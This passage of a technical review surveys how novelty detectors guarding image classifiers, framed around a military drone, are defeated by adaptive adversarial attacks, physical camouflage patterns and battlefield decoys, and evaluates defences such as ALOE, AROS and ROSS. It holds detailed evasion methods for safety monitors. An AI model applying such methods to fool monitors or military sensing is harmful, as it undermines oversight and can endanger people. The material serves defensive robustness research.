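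Two of the detectors used a network trained to recognise adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of attacks that ignored them. The informed attacker succeeded every time, and had to alter the images only 10 to 13% more than without a detector.

Another detector looked for unusual activity in directions along which the training images hardly vary. It worked on the digits because their borders are almost always black, and the attack had left faint marks there. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such borders, and on them the difference between attacked and original images disappeared. A third detector estimated how densely the training images' features cluster around those of the new image, a measure similar to the nearest-neighbour score. On CIFAR-10, it rated attacked images as more typical than the originals 80% of the time, even though the attack was not designed to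 evade the detector.

The most resistant of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested classifies each image repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and flags images for which the answers vary. It looked fairly secure against their first attack designed with knowledge of the detector, still catching 60% of the attacked images. They traced the attack's failure to the quantity they were optimising, whose size varied too much for gradient descent to work well. They then fixed several random versions of the network and looked for one change to the image that fooled all of them, which succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, this took about five times as much distortion as attacking the network without the detector, but people still could not see it.

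Five of the ten detectors made attacks no harder for the informed attacker, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

### Inspecting a whole batch

A detector might do better with many images at once, since a shift too small to notice in one could show up across a hundred. One of the ten methods tests whether a set of images known to be natural comes from the same source as a second set, which is either all natural or all attacked. It measures how far apart the two sets are using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, then shuffles images between the sets many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large.

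The test failed even against an attacker who knew nothing about it. It missed a set of 100 attacked digits and a set of 10,000 attacked photographs, the entire CIFAR-10 test set. In theory, the statistic can detect any difference between two sources, but the exact version takes too long to compute, so everyone uses an approximation. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this test than against testing inputs in batches.

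Pooling evidence over video frames, as Cai and Koutsoukos did for the braking system, has a related weakness. An attacker can make the pooled total shrink instead of grow by giving every frame an ordinary score, with a p-value around 0.5. But the attacker has to succeed on nearly every frame, which is harder than succeeding once.

### Manipulated images of unfamiliar things

*Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) started from unfamiliar images, whereas the attacks on those ten detectors started from familiar ones. It altered the images until the network assigned a chosen label with high confidence. If the detector relies on that confidence, the same alteration fools both the network and the detector. For example, a change that makes the drone's network label an unknown vehicle "civilian truck, 99%" also makes the detector accept the image.

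The study used 11 networks but only two novelty detectors, both protecting classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One was ODIN, which divides the raw scores by a large constant before applying softmax and alters each image slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, which tends to rise more for familiar images. The other was a classifier trained with artificial borderline images to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes for unfamiliar images. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the detectors caught roughly 85% of unaltered unfamiliar images. The table shows how many manipulated ones they missed.

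| Source of the unfamiliar image | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Confidence-trained, 8/255 | Confidence-trained, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

The often-quoted figure of 99.8% is for one detector and one source of images, at the larger budget. ODIN did well on random noise with one network, but with another its miss rate was close to 100%.

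The attack's search must be failing against the confidence-trained detector, which looks much stronger because its miss rate levels off below 50%. Sehwag and colleagues found that the miss rate stayed well below 100% even when they removed the limit on how much the attack could change the image. Without that limit, an attacker could replace the image with a familiar photograph, which the detector is designed to accept 95% of the time. The researchers suspected that the network's gradients were too uninformative to guide the attack.

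Chen and colleagues attacked in both directions with a far smaller budget of 1/255, a single brightness level. Their best detector on CIFAR-10 combined ODIN with outlier exposure, which means training the classifier to give every class equal probability on a large collection of miscellaneous images. Ten steps of PGD raised its FPR95 from 4.17% to 99.02% and lowered its AUROC from 98.6% to 34.3%. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually rates unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones.

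These figures come from attacking familiar and unfamiliar images together. The attack lowers the scores of familiar images, so the threshold has to drop to keep accepting 95% of them, and more unfamiliar images get in. A deployed detector's threshold is fixed in advance, so attacks on familiar images would increase false alarms, and attacks on unfamiliar images would increase misses. The damage also depended on the task. On German traffic signs, the same attack raised that detector's FPR95 only from 0.02% to 14%, while the FPR95 of plain softmax confidence rose from 1% to 98%.

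### Attackers without the gradient

Keeping the trained parameters secret gives limited protection. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training images and the defender the other half. The attacker trained a copy of the defended network, attacked the copy and tried the resulting images on the original. For one of the detectors trained on adversarial examples, 98% of these images fooled the original. The attack needed only about 4% more distortion than it did when there was no detector.

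An attacker can also estimate the gradient by changing groups of pixels and observing the output. Sehwag and colleagues did this with a commercial content-moderation service that returned confidence percentages. They altered 30 harmless images so that the service assigned each one to each of its four categories of objectionable content, using about 3,000 queries on average. At 20 frames a second, someone with a recovered drone on a workbench could submit that many images in two and a half minutes. They would need access to the confidence scores, and the search would be slower if the system output only "accepted" or "flagged".

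### Attacks on the classifier alone

Some published tests of detectors attack only the classifier. They use PGD to find a change that produces a wrong label, and any effect on the familiarity score is incidental. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, compared attacks on the classifier and the detector for OSAD, a defence that trains the classifier on attacked images and adds layers that remove noise. An attack on the classifier cut its accuracy to 41.9% but left the detector's AUROC at 81.3%. An attack of the same size on the detector cut AUROC to 54.4% and left accuracy at 77.7%. OSAD's designers had tested only attacks on the classifier, which made the detector look much safer than it was.

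*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) also attacked only classifiers, and tested whether 16 novelty detectors could identify the attacked images. All 16 are post-hoc, meaning that engineers can add them to a finished network without retraining it, and almost all failed. For a standard ImageNet network under PGD, the maximum softmax probability distinguished attacked images from untouched ones with an AUROC of 4%, because the attack had made the network more confident than usual in the wrong label.

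Two detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance were partial exceptions. The original version reached an AUROC of 99.95% in the same test, but only 49% against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The gap is probably because PGD uses its whole budget and pushes the features far from where they normally lie, while DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes.

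The 99.95% result also does not hold against an attacker who includes the distance when computing the attack. Chen and colleagues had run such an attack on CIFAR-10 four years earlier, and it lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 88.5% to 32.5% at a perturbation budget of 1/255.

The two groups disagree about whether a novelty detector should flag images altered to fool the classifier. Chen and colleagues argue that a familiar object with an invisible change is still familiar, so a detector is right to accept it. In their test, detectors set to flag 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images flagged between 4% and 13% of the altered ones. Lorenz and colleagues count similar results as failures and conclude that post-hoc detectors are not ready for real use. On either view, it is dangerous for a classifier to label an altered image of a truck "military vehicle", and a working novelty detector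 may well let that image through.

Both lines of work lead to similar advice on testing. Carlini and Wagner recommend using a strong iterative attack to minimize a single function that is lowest when the image both fools the classifier and escapes the detector. They also recommend testing on more than one dataset and reporting how many attacks the detector catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Lorenz and colleagues set out four levels of testing that start with strong standard attacks and end with adaptive ones. They do not regard the last level as the ultimate goal for novelty detectors in general, but it is the most important level for a detector that guards a system against an opponent.

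### Training on attacked images

The most common way to harden a detector is adversarial training, in which engineers train the network to answer correctly on attacked images. If those images are all of familiar kinds, the network remains more vulnerable to attacks on unfamiliar ones. Sehwag and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and found that an attack could force a chosen label on 22.9% of familiar images, 44.9% of ImageNet photographs, and 87.9% of images that began as random noise. When they added a "background" class and trained it on 5,000 attacked ImageNet photographs, the ImageNet figure fell to 7.4%.

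Chen and colleagues built a similar idea into a method called ALOE. It chooses the network's parameters θ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,-\log F_\theta(x+\delta)_y\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,U\big)\Big]$$

The first term covers in-distribution images. PGD alters each image to reduce the network's confidence in the correct label *y* as much as it can, and training then restores that confidence. The second term covers outliers, drawn from a huge collection of small web images. PGD alters these to make the network's predicted probabilities as uneven as it can, and training pushes the probabilities back towards the uniform distribution *U*. The constant λ balances the two terms.

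On CIFAR-10, with both familiar images and outliers attacked within a budget of 1/255, ALOE's AUROC was 91.3%. Training on attacked familiar images and unaltered outliers gave 78.4%, and training without outliers gave 66.7%. Much of the improvement therefore came from attacking the outliers during training. Even so, ALOE's FPR95 under attack was 54%, or 42% with ODIN added. On CIFAR-100, the best version still had an FPR95 of 88.5%.

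One brightness level is a very small budget, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that images look unchanged to people even at eight levels (8/255). They retrained the main defences for that larger budget and attacked the detection score directly. The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight collections of unfamiliar images. HAT is a form of adversarial training that loses less accuracy on unaltered images, and ATOM is designed to defend only against attacks on unfamiliar images.

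| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large undefended network, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| HAT, Mahalanobis | 78.9% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 36.9% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ALOE, softmax | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| Adversarially trained discriminator | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

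The detector that did best on untouched images dropped to zero, meaning that practically every attacked unfamiliar image scored as more familiar than every attacked familiar one. The last column is the harshest test because the attacker moves both groups of scores towards each other. An attacker who wants to get one strange vehicle past the drone controls only that vehicle's image, so the column for unfamiliar images is closer to that case. ALOE did little better than chance in that column.

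Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed the discriminator method in the bottom row. A network already hardened by HAT turns each image into features, a generator produces fake features, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the features of familiar images from everything else. The generator is trained to fool the discriminator, so its output already resembles an attack. The researchers therefore attacked only the real images during training, both the familiar ones and a set of food photographs that served as outliers.

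The hardened features were essential. Replacing them with features from an ordinary network lowered AUROC under the two-sided attack from 69.3% to 2.9%. The researchers tested their own method with 100 steps of PGD and the others with only 10, which gave the other methods an advantage. On CIFAR-100, however, the discriminator's AUROC under the two-sided attack was only 55.3%.

Adversarial training also makes detection worse when there is no attack. On untouched images, the large undefended network had an AUROC of 99.5%, compared with 94.3% for the discriminator. A drone with the hardened detector would therefore miss more ordinary out-of-distribution inputs, raise more false alarms, or both.

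### Features that settle back into place

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, tried to make the features themselves resist adversarial perturbations. Their method, AROS, takes a classifier adversarially trained on in-distribution images and removes its last layer to obtain features. It then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and draws samples from the low-probability regions. These samples stand in for out-of-distribution inputs, so AROS needs no collection of outlier images.

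The features next pass through a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer in which they change continuously over time according to a learned rule:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z)$$

An equilibrium is a point where *h* is zero, so the state stops changing. It is asymptotically stable if a state that starts close enough stays close and eventually returns to it. For example, in $dz/dt = -(z-z^*)$, the distance from the equilibrium *z*\* shrinks by a factor of *e* in each unit of time, so a disturbance of 1 falls to 0.007 after five units. Training pushes familiar and unfamiliar features toward separate stable equilibria, and a final layer is designed to keep those equilibria far apart.

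For rules with many dimensions, stability depends on the matrix of rates at which *h* responds to small changes around the equilibrium. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, nearby states return to the equilibrium. Checking eigenvalues during training would be awkward, so AROS relies on a simpler sufficient condition. Each diagonal entry must be negative, and its absolute value must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

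Under attack, the method raised detection performance from 37.8% to 80.1% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar ones, and from 29.0% to 67.0% with the roles reversed. Both pairings are difficult because the two datasets are so similar. When both kinds of image were attacked with 1,000 steps of PGD, no other detector in the comparison had an AUROC above 50% at 8/255.

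The theorem behind the method applies only to states that start close enough to an equilibrium, and it does not show that every change of 8/255 to an image keeps the features that close. Training also encourages the condition on the matrix but does not guarantee it. The 80.1% is therefore a measured result and does not prove robustness to every change within the budget.

A layer that shrinks disturbances also shrinks the gradient that an attacker follows, so PGD could fail even if the detector is not secure. Mirzaei and Mathis partly addressed this by also running AutoAttack and an adaptive version of it. AutoAttack is a suite of four attacks, only two of which are variants of PGD.

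### Noise and medians

Retraining a network takes a lot of computation and isn't always possible. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) proposes ROSS, a post-hoc method that builds on an existing score. ROSS makes 25 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and scores them all. It then computes the median score, $S_{\text{med}}$, and the median distance of the scores from that median, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$. An attacker has to shift the scores of about half the copies to move the median, and a change tuned precisely to one version of the image may not work once noise is added.

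The spread carries information too. Stoica and colleagues expect the scores of familiar images to stay steady under noise and those of unfamiliar images to jump about. But some very strange images get steady low scores, so ROSS rewards steadiness only when the median is already high:

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\,S_{\text{med}}-S_{95})\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

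Here $S_{95}$ is the level that 95% of held-out familiar images exceed, and λ is 0.05. Suppose $S_{95}$ is 0.60. An image with a median of 0.80 gets a final score of 1.30 if its spread is 0.02, and 0.90 if its spread is 0.10. An image with a median of 0.50 stays at 0.50 whatever its spread.

Without ROSS, a score-raising attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 reduced the AUROC of softmax confidence to 3.76%. Four versions of ROSS, each built on a different score, reached 51% to 59% under the same attack, and 52% to 59% under the score-lowering attack, which an opponent could use to force false alarms. Both ranges are little better than chance, though the first is a large improvement on 3.76%. The best version still had an FPR95 of 82% under the score-raising attack. On CIFAR-100, every version fell below chance, at 37% to 45%. ROSS did better against smaller changes of 2/255, with an AUROC of 78% to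 81% on CIFAR-10 and 61% to 65% on CIFAR-100.

Score-lowering and score-raising attacks are worth testing separately. PRO, an earlier method, searches around each image for a small change that lowers its score, on the expectation that the scores of unfamiliar images will fall further. Combined with one common score, PRO had an AUROC of 56% against the score-lowering attack at 8/255 and only 11% against the score-raising one. Tested only against the score-lowering attack, it would have ranked level with ROSS.

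The amount of noise in ROSS sets a trade-off between ordinary performance and resistance. These figures are for one version on CIFAR-10.

| Noise level | FPR95, no attack | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, score raised, 4/255 | AUROC, score raised, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 32% | 91.2% | 55.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 89.6% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 (the standard setting) | 46% | 84.7% | 71.6% | 54.3% |
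| 0.25 | 82% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 50.5% |

At the highest noise level, the attack hardly changes the result, but only because the detector already performs poorly without it. Stoica and colleagues describe the standard setting as a small sacrifice on clean images. Compared with the lowest noise level, it raises the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 32% to 46%, an increase that could matter to a drone crew.

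ROSS at least adds little computing time. A desktop graphics card processes the 25 copies together, so the time per image rises only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

The main attack in these experiments followed the gradient of the underlying score and ignored the noise, the median and the steadiness bonus. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack on the ROSS score itself, which averages the gradient over many random draws of noise. It was weaker, leaving AUROC about three points higher than the main attack did. They cite earlier work in which such averaging helped only at much higher noise levels, and they report that attacks without access to the gradient could not reliably lower ROSS's performance with perturbations of up to 8/255.

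But an attacker who knows about ROSS can still use the simpler attack, so a properly tuned adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. The weaker result suggests that the search missed stronger attacks, as it did in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the network with randomly disabled parts. The adaptive test also used only five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255. The standard version with 25 copies still needs the same test at 8/255, where its AUROC is already close to 50%.

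## Decoys, camouflage and other physical deceptions that look familiar

An opponent who can change only the scene cannot control individual pixel values. Faint computed changes are of little use, because distance, lighting and camera angle distort them before they reach the sensor. But the opponent can show the drone something its detector already accepts. A decoy resembles a target from the training data, and good concealment resembles empty background. A pattern that confuses the network can also pass for dirt, shadow or foliage.

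### Why a decoy scores as familiar

Suppose the drone's camera captures a 100-metre-wide area of ground in an image 1,280 pixels wide. Each pixel spans about 8 cm, so a seven-metre truck is about 90 pixels long. The bolts, seams and wood grain that would reveal a plywood truck at close range are smaller than a pixel. The network labels the decoy "military vehicle" with 96% confidence, and the familiarity score is, say, 0.80, well above the threshold of 0.60.

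Switching to another kind of score would not help much against a decoy whose image closely matches those of real trucks. The classifier is confident, the features fall among those of the training trucks, a density model rates the image about as likely as theirs, and the usual neurons are active. Strictly speaking, the decoy is out-of-distribution because the training photographs showed real vehicles, but the detector receives only the image, which the decoy's maker designed to match that of a real truck.

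A convincing decoy may not take much craftsmanship. The Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, by two US air defence officers, describes Ukrainian decoys of the Patriot air defence system made from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. Jamming and air defences have pushed both sides towards cheap reconnaissance drones, and the decoys look real enough in the low-resolution video these drones take from altitude. Analysts sometimes spot the fake when they review the strike footage, but by then the real unit has had time to fire or move.

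Decoys also imitate more than shape. The BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* describes Russian products that mimic engine heat and soldiers' radio traffic, reflectors that mislead radar, and uniformed dummies with heating wire under their jackets. Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* (2025) reports decoy guns with solar-powered barrel heaters, smoke launchers that simulate firing, and robotic platforms that move them. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) reports that a Chinese manufacturer advertises inflatables with realistic heat and radio-frequency signatures, which is a marketing claim rather than a test result. If a decoy is warm in the right places, a novelty detector that works on thermal images is no better protected than one that works on video.

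The surroundings matter too, especially for a detector that scores the whole frame. Ukrainian troops told the BBC that a convincing gun position needs wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets. The Modern War Institute reports that a team stays near Patriot decoys to reposition the fake radar and launchers, so that the site shows normal activity over time. Pooling scores across successive frames would give a detector no extra evidence against such a site, because every frame looks ordinary.

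### Documented hits and claimed totals

Reports of decoys are most reliable when the deceived side admits the mistake. In January 2026, a drone from Russia's Rubicon unit struck what looked like a Ukrainian F-16 fighter on an air base about 200 km from the front. The newsletter Trench Art (2026) reported that the drone's video showed drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape, and that Rubicon conceded the aircraft was a fake. Forces News describes a Russian video of a strike on an inflatable M270 rocket launcher, but in that case the man who designed the decoy identified it.

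Totals for the weapons that decoys have drawn are harder to trust, because the numbers all come from the side that benefits from them. A volunteer who makes plywood M777 howitzers told the BBC that one of them, nicknamed Tolya, had survived hits from at least 14 Lancet attack drones. At about $35,000 each, those drones would have cost $490,000, while such a decoy costs $500 to $600. The Ukrainian outlet Mezha, in an article raising money for more decoys, gives the count as 16. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* reports a 2022 claim by an unnamed Ukrainian official that wooden rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles.

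The Modern War Institute's evidence on Patriot decoys is indirect. Russian officials claimed that their forces had destroyed at least five of the systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, yet Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still operating Patriots. The two officers take this mismatch as proof that the decoys work, but it could also have arisen because Russian officials exaggerated their successes.

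Aerial decoys imitate a radar return. Maurin's 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes two Russian drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly enough to make them look like an armed Shahed. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Ukraine's air force spokesman told the BBC that about half the drones in recent attacks were imitations. This estimate comes from a party to the war, but Maurin cites media reports of the same share. *Operation False Target*, a 2024 Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, describes a decoy that also has a live camera, which helps Russia locate air defences.

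Reports from the 2026 war in Iran are even less reliable. The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) found that widely shared videos of Iranian inflatable tanks were AI fakes. SeeCheck's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* found that a picture of painted jets supposedly hit in an American attack was also AI-generated, and noted that no official had confirmed speculation that a helicopter seen in strike footage was a decoy. The evidence that Iran used decoys at all is stronger. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* cites US intelligence assessments, first reported by the New York Times, that decoys and underground sites helped preserve the country's missiles. Those assessments don't measure how many weapons were wasted on decoys.

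### Concealment leaves nothing to flag

If the drone flies over a truck under netting at the edge of a wood, the network may not find a vehicle. Some systems compute a familiarity score for each object the network finds, so if it finds none, the monitor has no score to compare with its threshold. Other systems score the whole frame, but this frame looks familiar because the training data probably included many similar pictures of empty woodland.

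Even an imperfectly hidden truck has little effect on a frame-level score. In the 100-by-56-metre frame, a truck measuring 7 by 2.5 metres covers about 0.3% of the area. If the detector uses the average reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder, and the truck's pixels have ten times the usual error, the average rises by less than 3%. Ordinary variation between frames could easily hide a change that small.

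Decoys and concealment work well together. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reported that Russian troops were placing deliberately visible dummy weapons near much better-hidden real ones. A drone's novelty detector could then score both the fake launcher and the apparently empty ground beside it as acceptable. The Chinese catalogue that Militarnyi describes also offers inflatable hangars and heated camouflage shelters, which make it look as if real equipment is hidden inside.

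Decoys now play a larger role because large equipment has become difficult to hide from drones, according to Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Militarnyi cites. In March 2026, the US military released a video of strikes on Iranian missile launchers disguised as trucks. According to Militarnyi's *U.S. Destroys Iranian Missile Launchers Disguised as Trucks*, the footage shows that American forces could detect the launchers and track their movements. Such a launcher might have looked like ordinary traffic in a single photograph, but its movements over an hour could reveal the disguise. Armies release videos of the launchers they found, so the videos can't be used to estimate how many they missed.

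### Vehicle patterns under changing light and angle

Researchers have measured printed patterns more carefully than decoys, mostly against object detectors, which are networks that draw a labeled box around each vehicle or person in an image. The usual measure is average precision, which combines how many real objects the network finds with how many of its boxes are wrong. A perfect score is 1. In these tests, a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

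*R-PGA* (2026) tested several published patterns, and one of its own, on a 1:24 scale model car. It used about 1,200 photographs per pattern, taken from all around the car at downward angles of 30 and 60 degrees and distances of 20 to 50 cm. The table shows the average precision of YOLOv3, an older but widely tested object detector. Lower values mean the pattern worked better.

| Car surface | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
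|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpainted | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DTA pattern | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| GCAC pattern | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| ACTIVE pattern | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| R-PGA pattern | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

The GCAC pattern was among the best in normal light but did little in low light, so anyone who tested it only in normal light would have badly overestimated it. The best pattern held up in all three conditions, but the camera was only 20 to 50 cm from the model, which corresponds to roughly 5 to 12 metres from a full-sized car. A drone 50 metres up would correspond to a camera about two metres from the model, where the car fills far fewer pixels and the pattern's detail starts to blur.

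Steep viewing angles can also make a pattern seem more effective than it is. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports simulated tests with YOLOv3 in which average precision on an unpainted car fell from 97.6% at ground level to 45.3% at 60 degrees above it. A car with an earlier pattern, DAS, also scored 45.3% at 60 degrees, so the pattern had no measurable effect at that angle. Without the plain car for comparison, the low score would have looked like an effect of the pattern. The weakness at steep angles is not universal, since the plain model in the *R-PGA* photographs stayed above 0.9. The 2025 study also found that parts without the pattern, such as the tyres, remained strong cues for the detector.

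Attacks usually work less well outside the simulator. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), a pattern printed on film and fitted to a 1:18 model car had success rates of 66% to 73%, depending on the group of object detectors. These rates were lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes differed from the real ones, according to the study. A version of the pattern designed for an SUV still worked on a sports car and a minibus.

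*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) took a smaller step towards field testing by projecting aerial scenes onto a whiteboard in near-darkness, with a 3D-printed car in place of the original vehicle. Across all aerial samples, the object detector's confidence stayed below 0.22 with one method of generating the camouflage and below 0.55 with another, which could still count as a detection at a threshold of 0.5. The test had too few images to calculate a reliable average precision, and the paper claims only that such patterns could potentially work outside the simulator.

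All these figures measure how often an object detector misses a vehicle, not whether a novelty detector would have accepted the frame. The object detector might miss a car covered in a garish pattern, but the pattern might still lower the frame's familiarity score, which would make the drone return home.

### Patterns that pass for dirt or shadow

The threshold has to be low enough to accept ordinary variation. Suppose a clean truck scores 0.82 and a muddy one in the shade of a tree scores 0.66. With the threshold at 0.60, a truck with a mud-like pattern passes with a score of 0.64. The designer could raise the threshold to 0.70, but the drone would then also turn back when it saw the muddy truck.

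Pattern designers want a natural look because people are watching as well as software. *VFACamou* (2026) describes wearable patterns meant to defeat reconnaissance drones. It criticises earlier patterns for looking too unnatural to use in real scenes, and reports that its own look natural while making detection software less likely to find the wearer. But how natural a pattern looks to people is only a rough guide to its familiarity score. The score can depend on fine texture that people don't notice, and can be unaffected by an odd shape that they would.

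*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes an earlier attack that misled lane-keeping systems with a grey patch disguised as a dirty road repair. The attack often succeeded, but the attacker needed full knowledge of the model, and installing the patch took considerable effort.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) used only shadows to fool lane-detection software, which mistook bright gaps in them for lane markings. In simulation, the shadows caused lane violations in up to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario. The researchers also tried the attack on a miniature road and on a real car with a Comma 3X driver-assistance unit, and the car left its lane. The attack depends on sunlight, so weather and time of day limit it. But trees and fences cast patchy shadows on roads every day, and a novelty detector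 that flagged them all would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

Physical attacks can also start from unfamiliar objects. Sehwag and colleagues made physical versions of their manipulated unfamiliar images and found that these could fool traffic-sign classifiers.

### Physical attacks that do get caught

Some physical changes are easy to flag. Cai and Koutsoukos's detectors flagged every run with painted black lines meant to steer a simulated car off course. In the run they plotted, the p-values dropped almost to zero and the pooled evidence grew very large. The car's controller had learned from 14 hours of human driving, and black bars across the lane looked nothing like those recordings. The flagged runs included some that did not end in a crash, so the detectors were responding to the unfamiliar road rather than to the danger.

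Conspicuous vehicle patterns may have the same weakness. But the painted lines were large, which probably made them easier to detect. The 2021 study of lane detection also cites an experiment in which several small stickers on the road steered a Tesla Model S towards the adjacent lane. Small stickers alter few pixels, so a score for the whole frame might barely change. They also look more like ordinary road markings than two black bars do.

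Paint and printed patterns do not hide a running engine from a thermal camera or a steel body from radar. A plain plywood howitzer has the opposite problem, because it is cold and reflects little radar. Decoy makers therefore add heaters and reflectors, and drone operators in Ukraine compare several sensors before trusting a target, as the Snake Island Institute reports. Operators also look at behaviour and check databases. AI recognition models are among the countermeasures, but in September 2025 the institute judged that fully automated recognition of decoys was not yet possible.

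Engineers can also collect photographs of known decoys and train on them. Maurin expects a new imitation to work best when a system first encounters it, and expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise it later. This training improves the classifier, but it makes the novelty detector even less likely to flag decoys because they are now familiar inputs. The classifier alone then has to distinguish them from real vehicles, and the adversary can change the decoys' design.

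### How little is known about fielded detectors

Most of the reported battlefield deceptions fooled people who were watching video or a radar screen. A decoy that fools a trained analyst may also fool a network, but networks and people rely on different cues, so a decoy could fool one and not the other.

Maurin acknowledges this gap. He served in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, and has since founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in their success. He argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing and classification as well as the enemy commander. But he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", and adds that not every targeting chain is automated.

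Armies already seem to be preparing to deceive software. In November 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reported that Russian forces had placed uniformed mannequins along roads in occupied territory to imitate air defence teams. The Telegram channel that published the footage inferred that the mannequins were "likely" meant for drones that choose targets by themselves. Singer and Graham write in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (2025) that Chinese troops are learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that AI misidentifies them. This is evidence that the troops are training, but it doesn't show how well the methods work.

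The US Army is moving in the same direction. In October 2026, *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that deception was becoming a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the Army's new concept of operations. But its air defence units lag behind. According to the Modern War Institute, American Patriot batteries have no decoys of their own, and approval to use decoys effectively rests with division or corps commanders.

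Army exercises have measured the effects of a different kind of deception. AFCEA's *Army Authorities Expect New Tools To Help Advance TiC 2.0* describes an exercise in which emitters costing about $100 each hid a command post by sending false radio signals. The opposing side spent 40% of its resources or ammunition on a medical unit instead. The emitters misled soldiers about the source of a signal, so the result is weak evidence of how a camera-based detector would respond to a plywood truck.

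The closest thing to a public test on a deployed system used a civilian camera. In August 2026, the security professional Bill Swearingen helped cover a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drive it past a Flock camera, a type that police use to track vehicles. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes him as saying "We proved it was effective". He also says his patterns defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. Both claims are his own, and the video of the drive had not come out when the article was published.

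No miss rates appear to have been published for fielded military detectors facing decoys or camouflage, and armies have good reason to keep any such figures secret. Battlefield counts cannot provide these rates, because even if 14 Lancets did hit the plywood decoy Tolya, nobody outside the Russian drone units knows how many other crews looked at it, recognised it as a fake and flew on.

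## Deliberately setting off the detector

Decoys and camouflage work by keeping the familiarity score high. An opponent can also gain from a low score, because it sets off the detector's alarm and changes what the machine does. An alarm that an opponent causes on purpose is a forced alarm. If a drone's fallback is to hold fire, it won't fire on a truck that sets off the alarm.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) classes the computed version of this attack, which raises a system's estimate of its own uncertainty, as a threat to availability because it leads people or other software to disregard good outputs. In the paper's medical example, a doctor spends time rechecking diagnoses that needed no extra attention. The experiments cover only the opposite attack, which makes the system overconfident.

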